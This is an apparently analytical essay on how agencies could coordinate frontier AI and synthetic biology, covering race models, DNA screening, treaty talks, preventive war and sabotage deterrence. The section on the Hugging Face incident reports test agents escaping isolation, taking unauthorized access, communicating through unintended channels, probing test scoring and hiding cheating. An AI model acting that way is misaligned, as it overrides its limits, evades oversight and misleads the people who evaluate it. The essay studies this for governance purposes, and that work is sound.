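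The most important assumption for an agency is that each team chooses its level of safety only once, whereas in reality developers watch each other and adjust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. In the model, safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

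The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarize as a single rate, the effective hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its rival's capability reduces it. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety. If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even when its rival keeps racing, so constant racing is no longer stable. Between these limits, constant racing and a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety are both stable. For example, if α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

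If the hazard is between the two limits, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced. In such a case, an agency might not need the power to punish. It might only need to bring the firms together and let each see that the other has slowed. If the hazard is below the lower limit, only compulsion will slow them. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to make them slow down could still be far too high for everyone else.

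Faster progress on safety lowers both limits. If g rises to 0.75 in the same example, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms can sustain pacing at a lower level of danger. Public money for safety research could therefore make systems safer and also make restraint easier to agree on.

Fudenberg and Koh also nearly reverse the 2013 result on information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model, teams use information only to decide how far to cut their precautions. When the race continues over time, firms can also use it to respond to cheating. The newer model seems a better guide on this point, since AI companies release new systems often and study each other's. An agency would still have some reason to check speed and precautions without announcing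 exactly how far ahead each company is.

### Precautions or speed

A developer chooses how careful to be in the 2013 model and how fast to go in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An agency could regulate either, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two.

Gan models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. The model runs from when AI automates the programming work of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on the share of computing power for research on stronger models would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%. Making every company use 25% of its computing power for safety research, five times the starting share, would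 cut the chance only to 53.6%.

Time matters because safety knowledge accumulates and makes every later, more capable model safer. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard by 0.083. Gan calculates that impatience and neglect of the harm to rivals would lead a company to refuse a month's delay only if it reduced the hazard by 0.0075 or less. The desire to win accounts for the rest of the reduction that companies forgo. As in the 2013 model, adding competitors makes each one race harder.

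These figures illustrate a scenario. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose other inputs himself. When he assumes a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, competition for the prize explains 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it, compared with 65% in the main case. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, the model cannot reproduce the racing speed he assumes.

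With that caution, the comparison is a useful test of proposals. Gan applies it to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race. An international agency that only inspected precautions would not slow it either. Belfield's plan for governments to approve large training runs goes further, because a government could use approvals to control the pace.

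Gan also considers a case in which companies publish every research finding immediately. None could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. He accepts that real publication is slower and less complete. Publishing everything immediately would also make dangerous abilities available to anyone able to use the findings, so an agency concerned with misuse would find it hard to encourage.

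### Whether developers could simply slow down

Many developers say they want a common rule. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI company employees published in July 2026, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development across the whole frontier. An early version had 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support as companies, while Meta declined to comment.

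These people gave up little by signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or a pause. Critics of government intervention also worry that it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. But the companies could sincerely want a rule out of self-interest. In Gan's model, a common rule leaves the racing companies better off because a catastrophe would harm them too.

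Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. This may be too pessimistic, because between Fudenberg and Koh's two limits, a firm does better by slowing down if it expects its rival to do the same. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He also wanted companies to start designing the arrangements before the government became involved.

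Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the race "is not a law of nature" but the product of choices that the companies make (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He said that the companies say they would slow down if they could, and that they can, but "we shouldn't count on it". He called for governments to license frontier AI and for developers to prove to independent experts that a system is safe to train and to release.

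Amodei told the same meeting that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He added that the risks were bigger than any one company and required common testing standards.

Bengio is right that nothing physically forces a company to race. In the 2013 model, each company chooses its safety level, and one that cared less about beating its rivals would choose a higher level. But the model also shows that a leader that chooses too much safety may lose to someone less careful. Gan finds that when one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Unilateral restraint therefore helps, and companies can fairly be blamed for refusing it, but it is a poor substitute for a common rule. Bengio seems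 to agree, since he also calls for licences.

It is less clear which developers the rule must cover. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, reads a November essay by Amodei as implying that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland replies that this would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. The 2013 model supports the general point. Companies that slow down together can use their lead over outsiders to improve safety, but once that lead is gone, they are racing again, against developers in another country.

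## What happens where AI and synthetic biology have no common rules

Developers in rival countries work under different laws, and no specific law covers much of synthetic biology. These gaps can harm people far from the countries that leave them, partly because work moves to where the rules allow it. In 2016, the New York doctor John Zhang announced the birth of a baby with DNA from three people. US law in effect barred the procedure, so his team completed the treatment in Mexico, where, he told New Scientist, "there are no rules".

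An accident with a virus can endanger far more people than Zhang's procedure, which put one family at risk. The influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to strains from the early 1950s that many scientists suspect a laboratory or a vaccine trial released it, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, people on every continent caught influenza because of inadequate precautions that their own governments had no say in.

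Other countries may also never hear of a near miss in a laboratory, and laboratories there can then make the same mistake. WHO's health regulations require governments to report events that may become an international health emergency, but a spill of a dangerous sample that infects no one usually does not qualify.

Few researchers would emigrate for looser rules alone, since they depend on local colleagues, equipment and grants. The risk that ordinary research will move to the country with the loosest rules is therefore easy to exaggerate. The risk is more serious for the rare project that every careful country would refuse, because such a project needs only one country to accept it.

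### DNA orders and pathogen research

Biologists often order custom synthetic DNA from companies. A careful supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, the supplier asks what the order is for and may refuse it. Many of the largest suppliers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009.

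Screening costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. One such supplier can also make the others' screening much less effective. Suppose nine of ten suppliers screen, and each stops 95% of the dangerous orders it receives. The chance of stopping a dangerous order is 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%, if the buyer picks a supplier at random, but zero if the buyer deliberately chooses the one that does not screen.

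Governments have taken different approaches to screening orders for synthetic DNA. Under a 2024 US framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy only from suppliers that screen orders, but the framework did not bind buyers who used private money. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory, but it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. China's biosecurity law, in force since 2021, requires organizations to register purchases of listed equipment and biological materials, and bars private individuals from buying them.

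Rules on high-risk pathogen research differ just as much. This research includes experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters hope it will help them recognize future threats early, while critics think the risk of an escape outweighs the knowledge gained. In Canada, anyone who works with human pathogens above the lowest risk group generally needs a licence, regardless of who funds the work. China requires approval or registration for medium- and high-risk biotechnology research and allows only organizations established in China to conduct it.

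The United States licenses work on a list of especially dangerous biological agents, but otherwise it has relied mostly on conditions attached to federal money. The executive order of May 2025 ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that US officials consider poorly supervised. It also suspended such funding within the United States until a new policy was ready. An American company that uses its own money for an experiment outside the list may therefore face fewer checks than a university that seeks a federal grant for the same experiment.

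These countries are unusual in having rules at all. The 2021 Global Health Security Index found that 94% of the 195 countries it compared had no national oversight of dual-use research. Most of those countries do little research of this kind, so the figure exaggerates the present danger. The lack of oversight matters more as the equipment gets cheaper and more countries take up the research.

A common minimum standard for DNA suppliers would be one of the easier agreements to design. The industry already has a working method for screening orders, and a compulsory rule would protect careful suppliers from being undercut. Governments would still have to agree on which sequences to check and who keeps the list up to date.

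### The 2026 talks on synthetic biology

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity spent much of 2026 considering whether to keep studying new developments in synthetic biology. In 2022 they had set up regular horizon scanning, a search for new technologies that may soon matter. In *COP16*, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) complain that the parties' 2024 decision did not explicitly continue it, although some assessment survived on a smaller scale. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that wants stricter assessment.

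Only a temporary expert group survived, and it met in Montreal from 19 to 22 May 2026. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026), the parties had asked the group to identify the benefits of synthetic biology and the possible effects, good and bad, of the newest techniques. The group highlighted five subjects: AI and computational biology, organisms that clean up pollution, artificial cells, uses in conservation, and the engineering of microbial communities.

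Governments then met in Nairobi in July to prepare a decision for the full conference. The convention's science advisers forwarded a draft with two opposite versions of paragraph 8, both still in brackets. One would create another expert group, which might study how AI is combining with synthetic biology, uses in conservation, or methods for judging benefits and harms. The other stated that a new group was "not necessary". A paragraph on taking a precautionary approach was also in brackets, and states had not settled whether it should "remind" governments of this approach or "urge" them to take it. They had not even agreed to note that they lacked a clear method for spotting new developments and assessing their effects.

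There were rich and poor countries on both sides of the split. According to Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2026), in *CBD*, Egypt, South Africa and Tanzania spoke in favour of a new group, and the European Union, Japan, Mexico, Colombia and Cuba were among those that broadly supported it in writing. Argentina, Panama and Zimbabwe spoke against it. Panama called the groups a poor use of resources, and Argentina did not want new obligations or tasks. Australia and New Zealand also proposed in writing to end the process.

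*CBD SBSTTA-28* (2026), a position paper from the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, argues that countries need the capacity to research, develop and benefit from synthetic biology more than they need further assessments or horizon scanning. The network, whose researchers want to use the technology, expects engineered organisms to help where existing conservation methods are expensive and hard to expand.

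Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) makes nearly the opposite case, warning of "technology dumping", in which poorer countries receive unproven products they cannot check and then pay for any damage. Down To Earth describes a related worry that these countries will face the technology's risks without sharing its benefits. Third World Network also disputes the benefits the expert group listed. It argues that some of the seven listed as current do not yet exist, and that others rest on short studies by the developers themselves. It adds that the bodies that prepared a background study for the experts exist to promote the companies they represent.

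Both organizations are campaigning for an outcome, but the draft decision supports the second on one point. It describes the experts' examples of benefits, in a passage without brackets, as illustrative and not the result of an assessment. Governments were therefore discussing how to spread a technology whose benefits for nature nobody had checked for them. That is a good reason for an assessment, though not necessarily for another temporary group. The two demands are more compatible than they sound, because a country needs trained biologists both to develop these products and to judge those that others offer it.

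The negotiators ran short of time. They spent three of their four small-group sessions on the action plan for training and technology without finishing it, leaving one session for the more contentious draft decision. According to a United Nations transcript, Australia asked the meeting to record that the negotiators had never discussed the part of the plan from section 3.1 to the end of its table. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) notes that several of the summer's recommendations went to the full conference with much of their text still in brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed.

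That conference closed in Yerevan on 31 October. Its nearly 50 decisions include one on synthetic biology and one on assessing the risks of living modified organisms, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). Governments were choosing between two versions of paragraph 8, one providing a few more years of expert advice and the other none. Neither version would have let anyone inspect a laboratory or forbid the release of an organism.

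The draft also shows how slowly this system moves. Under it, the convention's staff would review all work on synthetic biology under the treaty since 2010, look for gaps and overlaps, and list what other organizations do. They would report before the parties' nineteenth conference, which will be in 2030 if the parties keep meeting every two years.

### Restraint without a law: mirror life

Scientists sometimes act before governments do. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other. A mirror organism would reverse both. Nobody has made one, and in 2024 researchers thought it was at least a decade away.

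In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal Science against making mirror bacteria. They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize such bacteria, and that natural predators might not keep them in check. Unless strong evidence showed these fears were mistaken, they wrote, nobody should create mirror organisms or fund attempts to do so. They published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could test their reasoning. Kate Adamala, one of the lead authors, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

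No treaty mentioned mirror organisms at the time, so this case shows that restraint does not have to wait for common rules. However, conditions were unusually favourable. Only a few laboratories had the skills, no company was selling a product, and the goal was far off. Chemists could continue to study mirror molecules as possible medicines, because the warning concerned whole organisms. In the race model's terms, the winner's prize was small and every team expected to share the harm. By contrast, frontier AI companies have customers and investors, and their rivals are a few months behind.

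The appeal also binds nobody, and an earlier one failed. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit on gene editing declared it irresponsible to make gene-edited babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced that he had done it. Almost all of his colleagues had respected the norm, but punishing him required a law, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally.

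### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, software agents broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. According to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), they bypassed the safeguards and gained unauthorized internet and administrator access. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal OpenAI tool not designed for that purpose, and the activity extended to one of the company's research clusters. METR, a research organization that investigated the incident, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

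OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face made it public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report would not have helped before then, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. Such a duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

Some governments require developers to report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell its AI Office about serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law includes a loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured, so a break-in that harms only computers may fall outside that category. No international rule requires a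 developer to warn other governments. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so the attacker and the victim were under one legal system. If the same agents had broken into a hospital network in Kenya, Kenyan officials would have had to rely on the company or US officials to tell them where the attack came from.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first short brief, on the incident, on 21 September. Bengio, its co-chair, said that researchers had long warned that three conditions could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what the developers intended), the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

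The panel concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with the agents. More worryingly, it claimed that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Some of the agents had concealed attempts to cheat in the tests. The panel therefore doubts that safeguards designed today will work against agents that can understand and plan around them.

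The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. The agents got out, so the isolation was inadequate, and even LeCun, who sees such incidents as engineering failures, could accept that. The second conclusion depends on why the agents acted as they did, which is much harder to establish from records of their messages. One incident also cannot show how common the problem is, although the panel drew on wider research. Proper isolation, independent scrutiny and incident reports make sense on either view, but they may not be enough if the panel is right about training.

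### AI tools for biology

Gaps in the rules for AI and for biology can make each other worse. Specialized AI tools learn from large collections of genetic and protein data and propose new designs, which can speed up the search for medicines. General chatbots explain methods and help solve problems in the laboratory.

AI design tools make it harder for DNA suppliers to screen orders, because screening software compares orders with known organisms and toxins. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in Science that this software had missed some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers on an update that caught most of these proteins. The episode went well because the researchers warned the industry first and the suppliers cooperated, but in most countries no law requires suppliers to install the update.

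The Third World Network reproduces further concerns about AI in biology listed by the biodiversity convention's experts. Users may be unable to find out how a tool arrived at a design, and it may not be known how an organism with no natural counterpart will behave. AI could also make deliberate misuse easier.

How much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology is hard to measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports one of the few randomized trials. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of practical tasks that resemble steps in work with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without AI.

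Those percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, different outcomes for two participants could have reversed the result. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and an analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who might ask better questions and make better use of the answers.

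Developers have been more cautious about their own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI again put a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in its "High" category for biology, which brings stricter safeguards.

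The results of the trial and of these assessments are both what one would expect if the models gave modest help. The trial tested whether the models affected people's hands-on work and found no statistically convincing effect. The companies asked whether they could rule out a dangerous effect, and they relied largely on written questions and expert judgement. They also assessed newer models than those in the trial, so a beginner in late 2026 may get more help than the participants did.

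The companies chose these safeguards largely on their own, and a competitor may choose differently. If one developer blocks dangerous biological questions while another publishes a comparable model that anyone can download and retrain, a determined user will go to the second. Differences between DNA suppliers create a similar gap, but a developer cannot recall a model that people have already copied, whereas a supplier can still refuse the next order.

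### Why countries may want different rules

Many governments would object to a single set of rules for AI and synthetic biology, with good reason. Nobody yet knows the best way to regulate these technologies, and countries that try different approaches can learn from each other's mistakes. A bad global rule would harm every country and be slow to change.

For example, the United States barred the three-person baby technique and Zhang finished his treatment in Mexico, but Britain legalized it in 2015 and licensed clinics case by case. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported eight births and published their results. There would be no such evidence if every country had adopted the American ban, and the evidence would probably be much worse if they had all followed Mexico.

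Countries also differ in their needs and values. A country that loses many children to malaria may accept more risk from a gene drive in mosquitoes than a country without the disease. In Nairobi, Belarus wanted the action plan to fit national priorities, and Bahrain asked for attention to religious and cultural values. The draft plan recommends judging applications case by case and in line with national circumstances. Even the Third World Network, which wants much stricter assessment, defends each country's right to decide for itself. It observes that many countries with strong research programmes are still reluctant to release engineered organisms into the environment.

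The arguments for letting each country set its own rules are strongest where the consequences stay in the country that made the choice. If a government approves a gene-edited crop that needs replanting every year and the crop does poorly, its own farmers bear most of the loss. The arguments are weaker for a gene drive in mosquitoes, which will cross the border whatever the neighbours have decided, and weaker still for a contagious virus or an AI agent with internet access. Countries also learn little from each other's experiments unless somebody reports the failures.

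Governments could agree on minimum rules in a few areas, such as screening DNA orders, isolating dangerous AI tests and reporting serious incidents, and leave the rest to national law. Small suppliers and poorer states would still need money and training to comply.

The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the biodiversity convention, already combines a common duty with national choice. Before a living modified organism is first shipped for release into another country's environment, that country must receive notice, so that its government can make an informed decision by its own standards and refuse the shipment if it chooses. The United States and several other large exporters of modified crops have not joined. The procedure also relies on countries being able to refuse a shipment, so it offers much less protection against an organism that spreads by itself.

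## How rivalry over a technology can lead to war

A government can't avoid the effects of a rival's growing power the way it can refuse a shipment of modified seeds. If it expects a new technology to let the rival dominate it within a few years, it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, one begun to avoid facing a stronger opponent later. Whether an agency could make such a war less likely depends on why preventive wars start.

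### Why states fight when both would rather not

War kills people and destroys much of what the two sides want. A state that would probably win should be able to get most of its demands by negotiation, which would spare both sides the deaths and destruction. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gives two main reasons why governments that understand this may still fight.

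Rivalry over a technology can lead to war partly because each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff or to hide them. In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and Japan could not reveal its war plan as proof without ruining the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

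The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later. This can cause a war even between governments that know everything about each other. The rising state would like to promise moderation in exchange for peace today, but both governments know that nobody will be able to hold it to that promise once it is stronger.

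In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of the Russian army. Even if Russia never attacked, it could have pushed harder in the Balkans and weakened Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the First World War by itself.

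### When war looks better than waiting

A simple calculation shows how large a shift in power has to be to lead to war. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a region. The declining state would win a war with probability q1 now and with a lower probability, q2, from the next period on. The winner takes everything for good, but war permanently destroys a share k of it. Both states value a gain in the next period at r times the same gain today, with r below 1. The bargaining in this version follows Fearon, and the permanent destruction follows Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

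An income of 1 in every period is worth 1 + r + r² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − r). To the declining state, a war today is therefore worth

q1(1 − k)/(1 − r).

The value of peace depends on what the rising state can credibly offer. Today it can offer at most everything, which is worth 1. From the next period on, it will concede only enough to stop the other from fighting, and fighting will by then be worth q2(1 − k)/(1 − r). The declining state discounts that amount by r because it comes one period later. The best peace it can hope for is therefore worth

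1 + r·q2(1 − k)/(1 − r).

War now is better if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − r and rearranging gives the condition for war:

(q1 − r·q2)(1 − k) > 1 − r.

The left side of the condition reflects how much the declining state loses by fighting later instead of now. The right side reflects the most that the rising state can offer it to wait. If power does not shift, the condition cannot hold.

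With r = 0.9, k = 0.2 and q1 = 0.6, the declining state attacks if its chance of winning will fall to 0.3. The left side is then (0.6 − 0.27) × 0.8 = 0.264, which is more than 0.1, and war is worth 4.8 to the state, while the best available peace is worth only 3.16. If its chance will fall only to 0.55, the state does not attack. The left side is then 0.084, which is less than 0.1, and peace is worth up to 4.96, compared with 4.8 for war.

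In the first case, war leaves both states worse off than an equal split in every period would. The split would be worth 5 to each state, while war is worth 4.8 to the declining state and 3.2 to the rising one. But the declining state has no reason to believe the rising state would keep to that split. After one period, the rising state could keep 76% and leave its rival only 24%, which is all the rival could then get by fighting.

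The result also depends on how hard the stronger state bargains. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps everything saved by avoiding war. After a fall to 0.3, it could still keep 44% of the income in each period. Peace would be worth 4.96 to it, so it would not attack. An institution that gave weaker states real influence over how the gains from a technology are divided could therefore reduce the danger, provided that the stronger state did not leave.

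### What an agency could do about it

An agency could slow the shift. Suppose the fall from 0.6 to 0.3 takes six periods instead of one, at 0.05 a period. The left side of the condition then never exceeds 0.084, so the rising state can always offer enough to keep the peace for another period. It would have to concede 84% of the income at first and somewhat less in each later period. The final balance of power is the same as before, but the states reach it without a war.

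An agency could also show how large the shift will be. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance is equally likely to fall to 0.3 or only to 0.55. On average it expects 0.425, which makes the left side 0.174, so it attacks. Inspectors could prevent a needless war by showing that the true figure was 0.55, but if they found that it was 0.3, they would confirm the state's reason for attacking. Inspection therefore works best when the fear is exaggerated or when the agency can also slow the technology down.

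Visibility may also help deterrence. A state usually has to choose to build the weapons that would make it dominant. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that rivals who can see such a project can deter it by threatening to attack (their paper is discussed in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*). If a project is easy to hide, a state may hope to finish it unnoticed, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone.

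Fearon points out that a rising state can even benefit from giving away some of its new strength. European powers sometimes did this through what they called "compensation", allowing each other matching gains so that none fell too far behind. The proposals to share frontier AI with other countries could serve the same purpose if the shared systems were good enough to affect the balance of power, but a leading state would be least willing to share those systems.

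An agency still could not force a leading state to slow down. The state would have to prefer slower progress to an attack by its rivals, and it has little reason to slow down if it thinks they are bluffing.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes offer the closest real test, because a bomb can change the balance of power quickly and a few sites are essential to making one. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors had access to the reactor. Israel feared that Iraq would build a bomb within a few years, though it did not claim that Iraq had one yet. It also feared that bombing the reactor after it had started could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Much like the declining state in the example, Israel thought it would soon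 lose its chance to act.

Inspectors might have noticed if Iraq had diverted material from Osirak, but they could not guarantee that Iraq would still admit them in five years, so inspection did not solve the commitment problem. The attack did not solve it either. Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its size only after the Gulf War of 1991. The attack deprived Saddam Hussein of the reactor, but some historians think it also made him more determined to get a bomb.

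The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is better evidence of what an agreement can do. Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment and closer inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. US officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one nuclear bomb from two or three months to about a year. A rival that expects a year's warning has less reason to attack immediately. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, and no country bombed its nuclear sites while it did so.

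But the inspectors could not keep the United States in the agreement, and President Trump withdrew in 2018. From 2019, Iran exceeded the agreement's limits step by step. By the spring of 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

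The agency's head said at the time that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. But their measurements of Iran's ability to make one were alarming. Inspections gave governments a common set of facts but did not prevent the build-up or the attack. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer say where the enriched uranium was. Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in 2026.

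In the model, winning a war settles the matter for good. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) criticizes the theory for not explaining how fighting removes the commitment problem. Bombing a few buildings usually doesn't remove it, since the scientists and the motive survive. An attacker may have to attack again every few years, with less information each time.

Israel and the United States could also expect to survive any retaliation, because neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. An attack on the United States or China would be far more dangerous. If war destroyed 70% of the income in the example instead of 20%, the left side of the condition would be 0.099 even with a fall to 0.3. The declining state would then narrowly prefer peace.

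### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two causes to AI and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe the same fear could prevent war. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published their strategy.

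"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that rivals would sabotage any state that came close to controlling superintelligence alone. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. The paper recommends that governments make these steps clear to each other in advance, and it presents inspection as a way to reduce the need for attacks.

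The model helps to explain why a government might take such risks. If it expects no chance of winning after its rival succeeds (q2 = 0), then with the other numbers as before, it prefers war now unless war would destroy more than 83% of the income. Damage to a few data centres looks minor compared with such a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) criticize the plan in *Against racing to AGI*, but accept that working deterrence would also prevent an AI race, and with it the pressure to neglect safety.

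Hendrycks and his co-authors mention two precedents. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme but decided against it. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries did not go to war over it. Governments often live with a shift in power that they had thought intolerable, so anyone who studies only the attacks will overestimate how often attacks happen.

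### Doubts about a decisive lead

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford, explains that the case for sabotage starts from the claim that superintelligence would let its owner dominate even nuclear-armed states. Fearon doubts this. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most mental work about as well as people, would provide neither a reliable way to destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in one strike nor a perfect defence against those weapons.

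Nobody could test such a strike in real conditions, and a defender could respond with decoys, random movements, computers cut off from networks and new ways to deliver its weapons. So even a state with a huge economic lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. They also mention a reason for calm: spies might steal the leader's advances and soon wipe out its advantage.

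Fearon's argument seems strong for any system people can build soon, because an attack that has to work completely the first time is difficult. It is weaker for systems far more capable than any expert, because nobody knows what they could do. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival will soon be capable of such an attack may still attack. A trusted scientific panel could reduce that danger, although a frightened government may trust its own intelligence services more.

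### Whether rivals could see it and stop it

A threat of sabotage works only if the government making it can tell when to carry it out. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government may miss an important advance until it is too late, or mistake normal work for a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. Unlike a data centre, a better training method can't be seen in satellite photographs. According to Rendall and colleagues, even tests of AI systems' abilities are imprecise and often misleading, so two governments could look at the same system and disagree about who is ahead.

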